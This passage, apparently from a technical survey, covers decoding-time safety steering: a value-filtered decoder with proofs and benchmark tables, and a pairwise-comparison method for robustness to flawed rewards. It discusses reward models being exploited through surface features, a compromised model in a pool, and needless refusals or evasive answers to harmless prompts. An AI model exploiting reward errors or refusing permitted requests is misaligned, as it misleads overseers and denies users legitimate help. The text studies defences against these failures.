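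That floor also applies to harmless requests. If the safety model refuses a fifth of them, the system will refuse at least a fifth. Applying the rule at every token would be worse, because small differences in style would keep moving probability to the refusal, and few long answers would finish. The design therefore makes sense for deciding whether to answer, but the rest of the text needs a different kind of control.

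### Filtering by a safety value estimate

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, supply a control of this kind. For each possible next token, they estimate a safety value $V$, the probability that the whole response will be safe if the model continues from there. The decoder may choose only tokens whose value is at least a threshold $c$:

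$$p_c(t) = \frac{p(t)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(t)\ge c\}}{\sum_s p(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(s)\ge c\}}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. The filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence to the original among all distributions that avoid the low-value tokens. Earlier methods instead multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V(t)}$, which amounts to a graded $g$ that varies with the text so far. Because $V$ lies between zero and one, this graded penalty can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of $e^\lambda$. The filter has no such limit, and it leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens unchanged.

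If the values are exact and some token always passes, Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never lowers the expected safety of a response, and that the chance of a safe ending stays at or above $c$ throughout. They also bound how often the filter interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. If the model is safe with probability $p_0$ on every prompt, the bound is

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

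For a model that is safe 90% of the time, the filter disturbs at most 2.8% of safe responses when $c$ is 0.2, 11% when it is 0.5 and 44% when it is 0.8. The proof follows the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$, as the text grows. Among responses that end safely, the expected next value of these odds equals their current value. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with this property reaches $k$ times its starting value with probability at most $1/k$. The odds start at $(1-p_0)/p_0$ and must exceed $(1-c)/c$ to trigger the filter, which gives the bound.

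In practice, a small neural network estimates $V$ from the model's internal activations, and errors in its estimates can break the guarantee. The method therefore adjusts $c$ on a separate set of safe responses until the rate of needless interference stays within a chosen target. The tests covered three models of moderate size, including Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), on three collections of prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses in a test that added random noise to the value estimates, with twice their normal spread. Controlled Decoding is one of the graded methods.

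| Prompts | No steering | Value filter | Controlled Decoding | Value filter, noisy | Controlled Decoding, noisy | Target for needless interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 65 |

The filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five noise levels, but some of the differences are small relative to the standard errors of about two to three points. As the last column shows, the settings allowed the filter to alter up to 85% of the already safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF. Controlled Decoding ran with λ at 0.2, which in the formula above changes the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so its weak results are little evidence about how stronger graded penalties would perform. The language model that judged harmlessness had also labelled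 the training data for the value estimator, which may inflate the scores of every method that used the estimator.

The filter does not strictly prohibit tokens below its threshold either. The decoder samples a batch of candidate tokens from the original model and takes the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest value. This can happen when the original model gives refusing almost no probability. If the tokens that pass have a total probability of 0.02, a batch of 20 candidates contains none of them about two times in three. Returning a fixed refusal whenever no candidate passes would make the filter a real one-sided veto.

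With several models, the filter fits a logarithmic pool well, because applying a shared mask before pooling has the same effect as applying it afterward. But $V$ depends on which policy will write the rest of the response, so the developer would have to estimate it for the pool, and the correct values would change with the user's weights. Einbinder and colleagues suggest extending the method to several objectives with a separate threshold for each, which would give every objective a veto. That would suit a list of prohibitions better than a balance between tone and helpfulness.

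### Stability when a reward is wrong

A reward model can overrate a surface feature, such as a reassuring phrase, and training or decoding will then exploit the error. *Swiss-Knife* claims a structural defence against such contaminated rewards. A small model proposes seven candidates for the next step of the response, and the tuned models score them. The system then compares the candidates in pairs, rather than pooling probabilities, and gives less weight to differences between uncertain scores.

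Karmakar and colleagues prove that if a system always takes the candidate with the highest score, an error slightly larger than half the gap between the top two can make it choose the runner-up instead. If the system adds up the pairwise results and samples from a softmax, the selection probabilities change at most in proportion to the error. For seven candidates, with the normal curve as the comparison function and both the temperature and the relevant uncertainty set to one, their bound limits the shift caused by an error of 0.1 to at most 0.48 in total variation distance.

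Much of this stability comes from sampling rather than from the pairwise comparison. Einbinder and colleagues show that an ordinary graded penalty is stable in the same sense, since errors of at most η in the values change the distribution by at most $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$. By the same reasoning, if errors shift one model's logits by at most η and that model has weight $w$, a logarithmic pool changes by at most $\tanh(w\eta/2)$. At a weight of one half, this bound is 0.24 for an error of 1 and 0.99 for an error of 10. The pool is therefore stable against small mistakes in a reward but has almost no protection against a compromised model. A greedy decoder is not stable even against small mistakes, because a tiny error can reverse a near-tie.

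The theorem also covers a simpler system than the one Karmakar and colleagues built, which rescales the scores again before sampling. Their main experiments did not inject false rewards. The closest test used 125 prompts about harmful topics to compare the pairwise method with a version that ignored uncertainty and left out the direct score. Judged toxicity fell from 0.089 to 0.047, though they note that evasive answers to harmless prompts may explain part of the fall. In the main comparison, the full system scored slightly lower than the untuned model on safety (0.964 against 0.975) but higher on quality (0.800 against 0.696). Sampling sometimes selected a mildly harmful continuation when the system should have declined, and they suggest using a harmfulness threshold to remove such candidates before selection.
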